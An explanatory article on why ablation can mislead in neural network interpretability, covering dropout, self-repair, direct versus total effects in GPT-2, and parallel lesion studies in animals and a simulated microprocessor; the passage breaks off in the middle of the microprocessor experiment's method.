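# Dropout, self-repair and the reliability of ablation in neural network interpretability

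## What ablation measures and why dropout might distort it

Ablation means removing one part of a trained neural network to find out what that part does. A researcher switches the part off, reruns the network on the same input, and takes the change in the output as a measure of how much the part mattered. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience and is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

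Dropout is a training technique that also switches parts of the network off, at random and at every step, so that the finished network depends less on any one of them. Removing a part may then change little even when the network normally uses it, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the part is unimportant. Some networks trained without dropout also compensate for missing parts, so ablation can be misleading for them too.

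### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its smallest part is the unit, or neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function and outputs a single number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. During training, the network processes an example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output was, and an algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

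GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and one MLP, a block of units that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later layer takes that sum as its input. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it.

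Since the residual stream is a sum, the logits are very nearly a sum too, and it makes sense to ask how much of a logit came from a particular head. (Only "very nearly", because a normalization step just before the logits rescales the whole stream by a factor that depends on everything in it.)

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The paper scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The average over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this measure over probability or accuracy because it registers partial changes and grows roughly in proportion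 to what each component adds. Components that raise both names' logits equally don't affect it.

### Removing a part and replacing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that one head supplies the name "Mary". Zero ablation sets that head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many sentences, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on an unrelated sentence, such as one about Alice and Bob. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. They instead used the head's average output over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names, which removes the information about *which* name the head was carrying but preserves the information that it was carrying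 a name.

Activation patching is more targeted because the researcher replaces the head's output with its value on a chosen second input, called the corrupted input. This could be the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John". In noising, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence but inserts the head's output from the corrupted one. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the head was necessary. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence and inserts the head's output from the original. If the preference for "Mary" returns, the head was sufficient.

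Noising and denoising can give different results, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. If either of two heads can supply the name (an OR gate), noising one changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads (an AND gate), noising either one removes the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. Zero, mean and resample ablation are forms of noising because they all break a working run, so they are weakest when another component can do the ablated one's job.

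*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes both ablation and patching as interventions on a causal model. The researcher overrides the rule that normally sets a variable and lets the rest of the calculation run. The paper also notes that researchers can read and set every variable in a neural network exactly, which they can't do in a brain or an economy. When ablation in a network misleads, the error is therefore probably in what people conclude from the measurement rather than in the measurement itself.

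### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of compensation in a language model, distinguishes two quantities that both tend to be called "importance". In the notation used here, *Y* is the output score and *Z* is the component under study, with normal value *z* on the given input and replacement value *z′*.

The total effect is the change in *Y* when *Z* goes from *z* to *z′* and everything downstream is free to respond:

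TE = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y(do(Z = z))

The direct effect is the change in *Y* when *Z* goes from *z* to *z′* and every other component, *M*, stays at the value *m* it had in the untouched run:

DE = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y(do(Z = z))

Ablation measures a component's total effect. To estimate its direct effect, researchers usually leave the component in place and convert its output alone into logits, holding the normalization factor fixed.

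The total effect of ablating a part can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. It is larger for early layers, which add almost nothing to the logits themselves but whose ablation does a lot of damage because it disrupts later parts. It is smaller when later parts compensate for the loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5, of which head A contributes 2.0, a later head B contributes 0.5, and the rest of the model 1.0. If A is zeroed and B is held fixed, the difference falls to 1.5, so the direct effect has size 2.0. But B's input is the residual stream, which now lacks A's contribution. If this change raises B's contribution from 0.5 to 1.9, the difference falls only to 2.9, and the total effect has size 0.6. Judged by ablation, A appears to supply about a sixth of the logit difference, although it supplied more than half.

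A different arrangement gives the same result. In this example, A contributes 2.0 as before, a later head C contributes −1.4, and the other components contribute 2.9, again totaling 3.5. C subtracts an amount proportional to what A adds, so removing A brings C's contribution to zero and the score is again 2.9. The score falls by only 0.6 because C no longer subtracts from it, although no component has taken over A's role.

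McGrath and colleagues illustrate this contrast with a toy model whose output is *y = x + f(x, u)*, where *u* is the input and *x* normally equals *u*. If *f = −x*, *f* always cancels *x*, so *y* is zero whatever the value of *x*. If instead *f* is zero when *x = u* and equals *u* otherwise, it adds nothing in normal operation but supplies the missing *u* when *x* is set to zero. In both cases, setting *x* to zero leaves the output unchanged. Researchers disagree about which case better describes real models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that when a part seems to switch on, the ablation has usually released an opposition already present in the intact model.

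Both arrangements count as self-repair, a downstream change that offsets part of the loss when a component goes.

### Dropout and its relatives

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) presented the technique as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training data that do not recur in new data. Training with dropout rate *p* now usually works as follows.

1. For each training example, draw a random mask that gives every unit in a layer a 0 with probability *p* and a 1 otherwise, independently of the other units.
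2. Multiply the activations by the mask, which silences the units that drew a 0.
3. Divide the surviving activations by 1 − *p*, so that each unit's average output stays the same.
4. Compute the loss, adjust the weights through this thinned network, and draw a fresh mask for the next example.
5. Once training is over, use every unit, with no mask and no rescaling.

At *p* = 0.5, a unit with activation 4 outputs 0 half of the time and 8 the other half, which averages to 4. PyTorch's *Dropout* documentation describes this version. The 2014 paper mostly uses a version that leaves the remaining units unscaled during training and shrinks the weights afterwards. Its *p* is also the probability of keeping a unit rather than dropping it, so copying a rate from one source to the other can swap the fraction dropped with the fraction kept.

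Dropout is meant to prevent what Srivastava and colleagues call co-adaptation. In ordinary training, a unit may learn to correct the mistakes of particular other units, and these corrections tend to fail on new data. When units are removed at random, no unit can depend on particular others being present, so each has to be useful in combination with many different sets of units. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

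Several methods work on the same principle. One multiplies each activation by Gaussian noise with mean 1 instead of by zero or one; a variance of *p*/(1 − *p*) matches that of ordinary dropout. In the 2014 experiments this did about as well as ordinary dropout or slightly better (0.95% error against 1.08% on handwritten digits), although it does not switch units off completely. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, skipped a random set of layer blocks for each batch of training images. Their networks were image classifiers whose layers, like a transformer's, add their outputs to a running sum. The chance of keeping a block fell steadily from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the end, so a network with 54 blocks used about 40 on average during training and all 54 at test time. When applied to transformers, the method is usually called layer dropout, and *Don't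 Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) treats "stochastic depth" and "layer dropout" as synonyms.

Ordinary dropout masks single numbers, while interpretability researchers typically ablate whole heads. A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that GPT-2's dropout rate was 0.1. Independent masks at that rate would zero all 64 numbers together about once in 10⁶⁴ draws, so training with ordinary dropout effectively never removes a whole head. Stochastic depth is much closer to ablation because it removes whole layers.

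### The argument in four steps

The case against trusting ablation in networks trained with dropout runs like this.

1. Training with dropout rewards a network for tolerating missing parts.
2. Tolerating missing parts requires redundancy: other parts must already carry, or be able to take up, what the missing part did.
3. Redundancy shrinks the effect of ablating any single part.
4. Researchers read a small ablation effect as a sign that the part is unimportant.

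If all four hold, ablation studies of such networks systematically underrate their parts.

Training with dropout rewards tolerance of missing parts almost by construction, because the loss it minimizes is an average over random masks. How much tolerance results, and whether it extends from what the mask removed to what the researcher removes, are empirical questions. The evidence is good for whole layers. *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that models trained with randomly dropped layers become resilient to skipped layers later, and Elhoushi and colleagues found that the average dropout rate during training predicts how well a language model withstands skipped layers. Ordinary dropout removes scattered individual values rather than whole attention heads, so a model trained with it may or may not tolerate the loss of a head.

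The link from tolerance to redundancy is also empirical, and more open to dispute than it looks. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) states the common view that dropout encourages robustness by "forcing redundancy". Liu and colleagues similarly hypothesize that dropout leaves a language model with several independent copies of a fact. The inventors of dropout instead expected the units within a layer to still learn different things. They considered the possibility that a network would protect itself by making many copies of each unit, but called it "a poor solution" for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to get it through a noisy channel. A better code spreads the information out and wastes less capacity.

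Dropout might also reduce the effect of ablation without distorting it. If dropout does break up co-adaptation, removing one unit no longer impairs the units that depended on it, so ablation removes little more than the unit's own contribution. The measured effect would be smaller than in a network trained without dropout, but it would be correct, because the total effect would be closer to the direct one. Finding that ablation does less damage in dropout-trained networks would therefore not be enough to show that ablation is misleading in them.

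Redundancy shrinks the effect of ablating a single part almost by definition, but the size of the reduction has to be measured, and it may be modest. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup behaviour seems to be lossy, so ablating an important component usually still has a noticeable effect, though a smaller one.

The last step is a claim about researchers' habits, and careful researchers do not stop at single ablations. But *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) treats self-repair as a real challenge for any method that defines importance by ablation, because it reduces the measured impact of components that other metrics mark as critical. Automated searches are particularly vulnerable, since an algorithm that ranks hundreds of components by total effect and keeps only the top ones will always treat a small effect as a sign of unimportance.

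### Shared coding and backup components

"Redundancy" in the second step covers two arrangements, which mislead the researcher in different ways. In shared coding, several units perform a function at once, so losing any one of them has little effect. With a backup component, one part performs most of the function, and another part contributes more when the first is gone. The invented numbers from above, with an example of shared coding added, show the losses that different ablations would produce. Each loss is a fall in a logit difference that starts at 3.5.

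| Arrangement | First part removed | Second part removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coding: ten units contribute 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Backup: A contributes 2.0; B rises from 0.5 to 1.9 without A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Opposition: A contributes 2.0; C contributes −1.4, or 0 without A | 0.6 | −1.4 (the score rises) | 0.6 |

Under shared coding, every one of these measurements is accurate. Each unit contributes 0.25, by both direct and total effect. But a researcher who ablates the units one at a time finds ten small effects and may wrongly conclude that none of the units matter, although removing all ten together would have an effect of 2.5. Ablating pairs barely helps, because the researcher needs to ablate the whole group, which no single measurement identifies. Shared coding can also involve more units than the task requires. If any six of the ten were enough,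 ablating one would have no effect, and damage would appear only with the fifth removal.

Backup distorts even a single ablation measurement. A's ablation effect of 0.6 is a poor guide to what A contributed in the intact run, and B, at 0.5, looks equally minor. Comparing direct and total effects reveals the problem for A, whose direct effect is 2.0, but not for B. In the extreme case, B contributes nothing until A is removed, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that such a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component. They construct a case in which the two have the same activation, the same influence on the output for small changes and the same (zero) effect when ablated alone, so no score computed from those quantities in the intact model can separate them, and the difference appears only after A is removed.

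Joint ablation, the removal of both parts together, reveals the backup. Removing A alone lowers the score by 0.6 and removing B alone lowers it by 0.5, a total of 1.1, but removing both lowers it by 2.5. The excess of 1.4 is an interaction effect, and it equals the amount by which B's contribution grew when A was removed. It does not prove that B is a backup in the everyday sense, because the opposing head C produces the same excess: the separate losses from removing A and C sum to −0.8, while the joint loss is 0.6. C differs from a backup in that removing it alone improves the score.

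### Dropout's disappearance from large language models

The first two steps of the argument concern dropout, which is mostly no longer used in pretraining large language models, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Liu and colleagues report that the dropout rate fell from 0.5 when the method was new in 2012 to 0.1 in models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5, with no reported use in Meta's LLaMA. GPT-3 still used it, according to Elhoushi and colleagues, while Google's PaLM used it only in the later fine-tuning phase. The usual reason for omitting dropout is that these models train on an enormous body of text only once, so they have little chance to overfit.

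Dropout may come back in another form. Elhoushi and colleagues argue for restoring layer dropout to pretraining because skipping layers saves computation (up to 25% in their runs) and the finished model can then run with some of its layers left out. A developer who took that advice would be deliberately training a model to withstand the ablation of whole layers.

The remaining two steps of the argument apply to redundancy from any source, not just dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropout. Finding self-repair in a network is therefore no evidence that dropout caused it, and training without dropout is no reason to trust a small ablation effect. Testing whether dropout adds redundancy requires comparing networks that differ only in their training noise. Within a single network, a researcher can check whether self-repair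 is hiding a component's importance by holding the downstream parts fixed or removing them as well.

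## Lesions in songbirds, rats, mice and patients

For about two hundred years, neuroscientists have damaged parts of brains to find out what those parts do, and they ran into the same difficulty as researchers who ablate parts of language models. An animal that behaves normally after a lesion may never have used the lost tissue, or something else may have taken over. These explanations are harder to tell apart in a brain than in a network, because nobody can hold the rest of a brain fixed while removing one part, and the animal keeps learning between the operation and the test. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers should borrow from neuroscience, including what it has learned about its own pitfalls.

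### Inferring function from damage

Much of the early evidence came from patients. In the 1860s, Paul Broca tied speech to an area of the frontal lobe because patients who had lost their speech had damage there. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) sets out the logic that neuropsychologists still follow. If damage to one area impairs ability A but not ability B, the result is a dissociation. On its own this is weak evidence, because A may be harder and so suffer first from any damage. If damage to another area impairs B but not A, the two results make a double dissociation, which difficulty alone can't explain.

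Double dissociations are also fairly robust to compensation because they depend on finding two opposite deficits. Compensation can hide a deficit, but it has no obvious way of producing such a pair. When a researcher finds no deficit, however, compensation may be hiding one.

Patients' lesions are rarely confined to one brain area, though, because strokes follow the blood supply rather than the borders between areas. Researchers also usually test patients days, weeks or years after the injury, when the brain may have reorganized. Bell and Bultitude see an inherent confound in using a permanently damaged brain to understand a healthy one. In one example they give, patients with lasting damage to the frontal eye fields, which help to control gaze, are worse at suppressing eye movements, but magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the same area make people better at it.

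Avinash Vaidya and colleagues argue in *Lesion Studies in Contemporary Neuroscience* (2019) that permanent lesions provide evidence that reversible methods do not, and that theories of brain function need to account for it. Recordings cannot replace lesions because they show which areas are active during a task, not which ones the task requires. For example, Slonina, Poole and Bizley note in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (2022) that recordings implicate the auditory cortex in nearly all auditory behaviour, yet rodents that lose it can still locate sounds.

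### Effects beyond the damaged area

In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley removed different amounts of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. Rats that lost more tissue made more errors, and the location of the damage made little difference. Lashley called this mass action. It could reflect coding shared across the whole cortex. It could also arise because a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own turns, and a larger lesion may impair more of these separate abilities.

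Slonina and colleagues describe a similar problem in modern hearing experiments. Animals without a working auditory cortex do badly at telling rising tones from falling ones when both sweep through the same range of pitches. When the ranges overlap only partly, the deficit is mild, because the first and last pitches are enough to tell the tones apart. A small deficit may therefore mean that the task had an easier solution, rather than that another part of the brain could do the auditory cortex's job.

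Early in the twentieth century, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow described a different problem, which he called diaschisis: a loss of function in undamaged areas that had been receiving input from the damaged one. He expected this loss to fade, which would explain why many patients improve after a stroke. If he was right, part of the early deficit comes from disruption to other areas and doesn't show what the missing tissue did.

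Some remote damage is permanent. Slonina and colleagues note that destroying the primary auditory cortex also causes part of the thalamus, which relays signals to that cortex, to degenerate. Surgery can also damage tissue near the target. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that lesions of a thalamic nucleus called Uva disrupted song when they included the surrounding tissue, and that damage to the surrounding tissue alone did too. Damage confined to Uva did not significantly alter the motif, the sequence of sounds that a finch repeats, but it did change how many motifs the birds sang in a bout. The last two groups had only two and three birds, so the evidence that the motif survived is weak.

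A second lesion can undo the effect of the first. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats ignored objects on one side after he removed the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain. He then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct gaze, from the undamaged side, and the cats responded to those objects again. The usual explanation is that losing the cortex weakens the colliculus on the same side, which the other colliculus then suppresses. Removing the other colliculus ends the suppression. Someone who saw only the effect of the first lesion would have concluded that cats can't orient to objects without visual cortex.

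In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), Martha Farah called the assumption behind such mistakes the locality assumption. It holds that undamaged parts go on working as before, so a patient's behaviour is normal behaviour minus the damaged component's contribution. In the terms used for language models, this means treating a lesion's total effect as its direct effect.

Farah's argument drew on small artificial neural networks that she and her collaborators had deliberately damaged. One modeled patients who lose their knowledge of living things but keep their knowledge of tools, which suggests that the brain stores the two separately. The network was divided instead into units for how things look and units for what they do, and its knowledge of living things relied mostly on the visual units. Damaging those units impaired knowledge of living things most, including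 knowledge of what they do. The functional units were intact, but they had relied on support from the visual ones. The pattern of loss, though real, therefore did not show how the network had divided up its knowledge.

### A learned skill without motor cortex

The motor cortex sends commands for movement, and most neuroscientists assumed that it also stored learned movement skills. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, tested this in rats at Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard. A rat had to press a lever, wait about 700 milliseconds and press again to get a drop of water. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), the rats learned this over 10,000 to 15,000 trials, and each filled the wait with its own routine, such as scratching the wall. These routines let the researchers see whether a rat was still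 using its old solution or had found a new one.

The team then destroyed the motor cortex and tested the rats again after a ten-day break. The rats performed their own pre-lesion routines on the first day back. Ölveczky (2015), in *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, reports that only one of 11 rats showed a significant effect.

Lesions made *before* training, however, prevented rats from learning the task. Eleven rats without motor cortex at first pressed the lever much like 15 intact rats, but their timing stayed erratic even after months. Ölveczky suggested that the motor cortex helps train deeper, subcortical circuits and is no longer needed once they can perform the skill alone. Lesions after training missed this role, and ablating a trained neural network likewise can't show what a part contributed while the network was learning.

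The lesions alone don't prove that intact rats perform the skill without help from motor cortex, because other circuits might have compensated for the damage. Each rat's own routine returned immediately, which makes relearning unlikely. Later work also found a plausible location for the skill. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, silenced two inputs to the striatum, a deep structure in the movement system. Silencing the input from motor cortex blocked learning but didn't affect a skill the rats had already learned. Silencing the input from the thalamus disrupted the learned skill and kept the rats from learning it again.

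These findings don't apply to all movement. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette that the standard view came largely from studies of fine, dexterous skills, which motor cortex lesions often impair severely. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that mice reaching for food pellets need their sensorimotor cortex throughout the reach and grasp. The role of motor cortex is partly unsettled even for learned sequences. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) call it "widely debated" in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* and conclude that it depends on how flexible the sequence has to be.

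### Temporary silencing against permanent lesions

Ölveczky's group also got the opposite result in the lever task with a different method. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Timothy Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that shuts neurons off for a few hours, into a part of the motor cortex involved in paw movement, and the rats could no longer do the task.

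Researchers discovered the conflict by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. An injection damaged one rat's motor cortex, so Ölveczky decided to destroy that area completely with a toxin to see whether the effect was the same. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, without having practised since. More rats showed the same difference. Stimulating the motor cortex through optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons that have been given light-sensitive proteins, also disrupted the skill.

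The motor cortex thus looked essential when the researchers silenced it for a few hours but dispensable when they destroyed it. Otchy and colleagues worked out a reason in zebra finches, whose song circuits are well mapped. Nif sends input to HVC, a region that song depends on. Silencing Nif with muscimol ruined the structure of the song. Permanent lesions of Nif also disrupt adult song, but only for hours to days, according to the summary in *Singing activity‐driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird*.

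Recordings from HVC suggested why the song came back. Losing Nif disturbed HVC's activity, which recovered over the following days along with the song. Otchy and colleagues attributed this to homeostatic regulation, in which neurons that suddenly lose input adjust their excitability until their firing returns to its usual level. On this account, HVC was always capable of producing the song without Nif once it had adjusted to the missing input, and no other region learned to replace Nif.

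*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction that came out of this work. An instructive region supplies information that the behaviour uses, while a permissive region supplies only background input that keeps another region working, as Nif does for HVC. In a language model, zero-ablating a head risks confusing the two roles, because it also removes the head's average output, which mean ablation keeps.

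Self-repair makes an important part look unimportant. Otchy and colleagues warned about the opposite mistake, because temporary silencing had made Nif look more important than it was. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Williams in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that acute manipulations can produce "effects at a distance". This amounts to diaschisis caused by a drug or a flash of light.

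Recovery without practice may not rule out that the rats had switched to another circuit, because such a switch may not always require practice. Caltech's *birds overcome brain damage to sing again* reports that zebra finches recovered their original song after researchers disabled most of HVC. The birds did so with the remaining 30% of the neurons there, without singing or hearing other songs in the meantime, and the researchers suspect that the repair happened through replay during sleep. Recovery after a ten-day break without practice therefore suggests, but can't prove, that the lost tissue had been idle. The finch experiment is stronger evidence than the rat experiment because the researchers followed the recovery in HVC itself.

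### Silencing the visual cortex briefly and for whole sessions

Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish a permissive region from an instructive one that other regions can replace. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1) in mice that had learned to detect faint visual patterns. Permanent V1 lesions immediately impaired detection, but the mice recovered much of their sensitivity within a week. Brief optogenetic silencing of V1 also impaired detection. Neither result could establish whether V1 normally played an instructive role in the task.

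The main experiment used 13 mice and had three stages.

1. Light silenced V1 on some trials, mixed in with normal ones. The mice did much worse on the silenced trials.
2. Light silenced V1 throughout every daily session, for six days. By the first full day of this, the mice performed about as well as they had without silencing.
3. The researchers went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The deficit returned on those trials.

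The mice had gone back to relying on V1 as soon as it was available. If V1 had been only permissive, the downstream regions would have had time to adjust during stage 2, and silencing V1 in stage 3 should have had little effect. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default circuit for the task and that other regions can take over when it is silent for long enough.

They also considered whether the downstream adjustment might have worn off between sessions, when V1 was active again. If it had, the mice should have started each day of stage 2 badly and improved during the session, but they began each session about as well as they had finished the last. Sustained light cut firing in V1 by only about 76%, so the mice may have recovered partly by learning to use the remaining activity. That can't fully explain the recovery, since mice with V1 destroyed recovered too.

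Anyone who tested the mice late enough after a lesion would have missed V1's usual role. Temporary silencing gave the better answer in the mice, but it was misleading in the finches, where the lesion was more reliable. We therefore can't tell from a disagreement between the two methods which one to believe, but it is a reason to investigate further.

Geneticists have found the same disagreement. Andrea Rossi and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of removing the function of *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth, in zebrafish. Knockdown, which temporarily blocks the gene's product, caused severe vessel defects. Most fish with a mutation that disabled the gene itself had no obvious defects. To test whether the knockdown chemical was simply toxic, the researchers also gave it to the mutants, which were much less sensitive to it. They found that related genes, the Emilins, were more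 active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish. Here the permanent removal was misleading because it triggered this compensation.

### One plan in two hemispheres

All these recoveries took hours or longer, but Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, found one that happened while a mouse was waiting to move. The premotor cortex holds a planned movement in short-term memory. When the researchers silenced it in one hemisphere with light, the activity that drives the coming movement quickly returned. When they silenced both hemispheres, the part of the activity that distinguished one planned movement from another did not return. Each hemisphere could still hold the plan alone after they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two. The intact hemisphere evidently held a copy of the plan, which corrected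 the activity in the other.

In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) measured how much performance this correction preserves. Their mice felt an object with their whiskers, remembered its position for 1.7 seconds and then licked left or right. The mice chose correctly on 83.9% of ordinary trials and on 77.3% of trials in which light had silenced the premotor cortex on one side. Guessing would give 50%, so the silencing reduced their performance above chance by about a fifth. Silencing both sides, the equivalent of joint ablation, shows that the premotor cortex plays a larger part in the task than a researcher might infer from that figure alone.

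This is closer to shared coding than to a dormant backup, because in normal trials the researchers could read the coming choice from either hemisphere. But in some mice the left hemisphere drove the right, so silencing the left also erased the plan on the right, and performance suffered more. Only mice whose hemispheres could hold the plan independently were well protected. Likewise, finding the same information in two components of a neural network doesn't show that either could work without the other.

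Chen and colleagues also trained artificial networks on a version of the task, and some of them learned to withstand the silencing of one half even though neither half was silenced in training. This happened only when the connections between the halves started out weaker than those within them, training changed only the connections within each half, and the units were nonlinear. The networks received noisy input, but their training included nothing like dropout. Their redundancy came from the way the researchers had built and trained them. The experiments on mice don't show whether noise in the brain plays the role of dropout, because no one compared mice with and without that noise.

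Pairs of areas elsewhere in the brain can also mask each other's importance. Slonina and colleagues describe a study in which researchers cooled the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone. Cooling either area alone did not produce the full deficit in locating sounds that others had often attributed to the primary area, but cooling both did.

Biologists distinguish redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job, from degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can do it. The genetic code is the textbook example of degeneracy, since several triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. The two hemispheres are near-copies, so their overlap is close to redundancy. V1 and whatever replaces it in the mouse are an example of degeneracy. Degeneracy is harder to find by removing two parts together, because the researcher has no obvious second part to choose.

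### Compensation over days and within one trial

A backup may also have to develop before it can help. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato, Itokazu and colleagues (2019) trained mice to shift their gaze towards a light. They silenced the area that controls such movements in one hemisphere for one second at a time. On the first day, the mice moved their eyes to the side opposite that hemisphere within that second on 7.1% of silenced trials, compared with 40.4% of normal ones. After about six days of repeated silencing, the figures were 44.5% and 52.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

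The other hemisphere had changed in the meantime. Among the direction-selective neurons the researchers followed there, the number that preferred the recovered movement rose from 18 to 69. In a separate group of four mice, the researchers waited for the movement to recover and then silenced both sides. The movement failed again, and 18.9% of the mice's responses came within the second, compared with 55.7% when only the original side was silent. Silencing both sides thus revealed the backup, as it had for Li and colleagues, but this backup had developed over several days through plasticity, meaning lasting changes in neurons and their connections.

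Recovery can take much longer. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches whose song was badly degraded for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The song then returned to nearly its original form, although some HVC activity remained abnormal.

| What the researchers disabled | Time to recovery | Proposed explanation |
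|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex on one side, briefly (Li and colleagues) | Within the same trial | The other hemisphere restores the plan |
| Nif in finches, permanently (Otchy and colleagues) | Hours to days | HVC adjusts to the missing input |
| V1 in mice, for whole sessions (Quintana and colleagues) | By the next day | Other regions take over detection |
| Eye-movement area on one side, repeatedly (Sato and colleagues) | About 4 to 6 days | Neurons on the other side change their preferences |
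| Inhibitory neurons in HVC, permanently (*Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*) | 30 to 90 days | Unclear |

Only the recovery within a single trial has a close counterpart in an ablated language model. The model's weights stay frozen during an ablation experiment, so it can't learn from one test to the next, and any compensation must happen within one forward pass, a single run from input to output. Evidence that brains recover over days is therefore not evidence that language models repair themselves. Even the comparison with premotor cortex is loose, because the hemispheres exchange signals in both directions, whereas in a forward pass only later layers can respond to changes in earlier ones.

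Frozen weights make the absence of a deficit easier to interpret. If a model performs normally without one of its heads, relearning can't be the reason. Either the head contributed little on that input, or the rest of the model could already compensate for its removal. But frozen weights also rule out the slow adjustment that restored the finches' song. If an ablation disrupts a later layer merely by depriving it of its usual input, the disruption will occur on every run, and the researcher may mistake it for the loss of the removed part's own function. To reduce this risk, the researcher has to choose a replacement value that disturbs the later layers as little as possible, or retrain the network after the removal.

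## Lesions in a microprocessor

Lesions in brains are hard to interpret partly because brains compensate for damage, and partly because nobody has a complete account of a brain to check the conclusions against. A microprocessor has neither problem, since its circuits do not reorganize when one breaks and engineers know what each one does. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried lesions on a simulated chip, and single lesions still gave misleading results.

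### The howling radio

The psychologist Richard Gregory had made a similar argument using a radio by about 1961. If removing a part makes a radio howl, that doesn't show that the part's job was to suppress howling. An amplifier can howl when some of its output leaks back into its input, and removing a part that had some other job may be enough to start this. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, recorded in 2006, Gregory recalled first presenting the argument at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence, held at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

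Gregory was criticizing neurologists who saw a symptom appear after the loss of a brain area and concluded that the area had been preventing it. He argued that removing an area leaves a different system, in which each part works differently because its surroundings have changed. He accepted that functions have rough locations in the brain, but he objected to inferring what each area does from what happens without it, and he thought brain imaging raised the same problem.

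The howl is a new symptom, so the mistake is fairly easy to spot. A lost ability looks like better evidence of what the missing part did. The chip experiment tested the inference that if a machine can no longer do something once a part is gone, doing it was that part's job.

### Breaking the chip one transistor at a time

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's video game console. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers and storing the result, then reads the next one. Transistors, which act as tiny electrical switches, perform all of these steps.

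The Visual6502 group had already stripped the casing from chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped 3,510 transistors and all their connections. A simulator built from this map computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run commercial games. This gave Jonas and Kording a complete wiring diagram and complete recordings, and let them disable any transistor without altering its neighbours.

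They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and lacked the hardware for a joystick, so the behaviour they studied was each game starting up.

The lesion experiment went as follows.

1. Force one transistor's input high, so that the transistor is stuck in its "on" state.
2. Start each of the three games.
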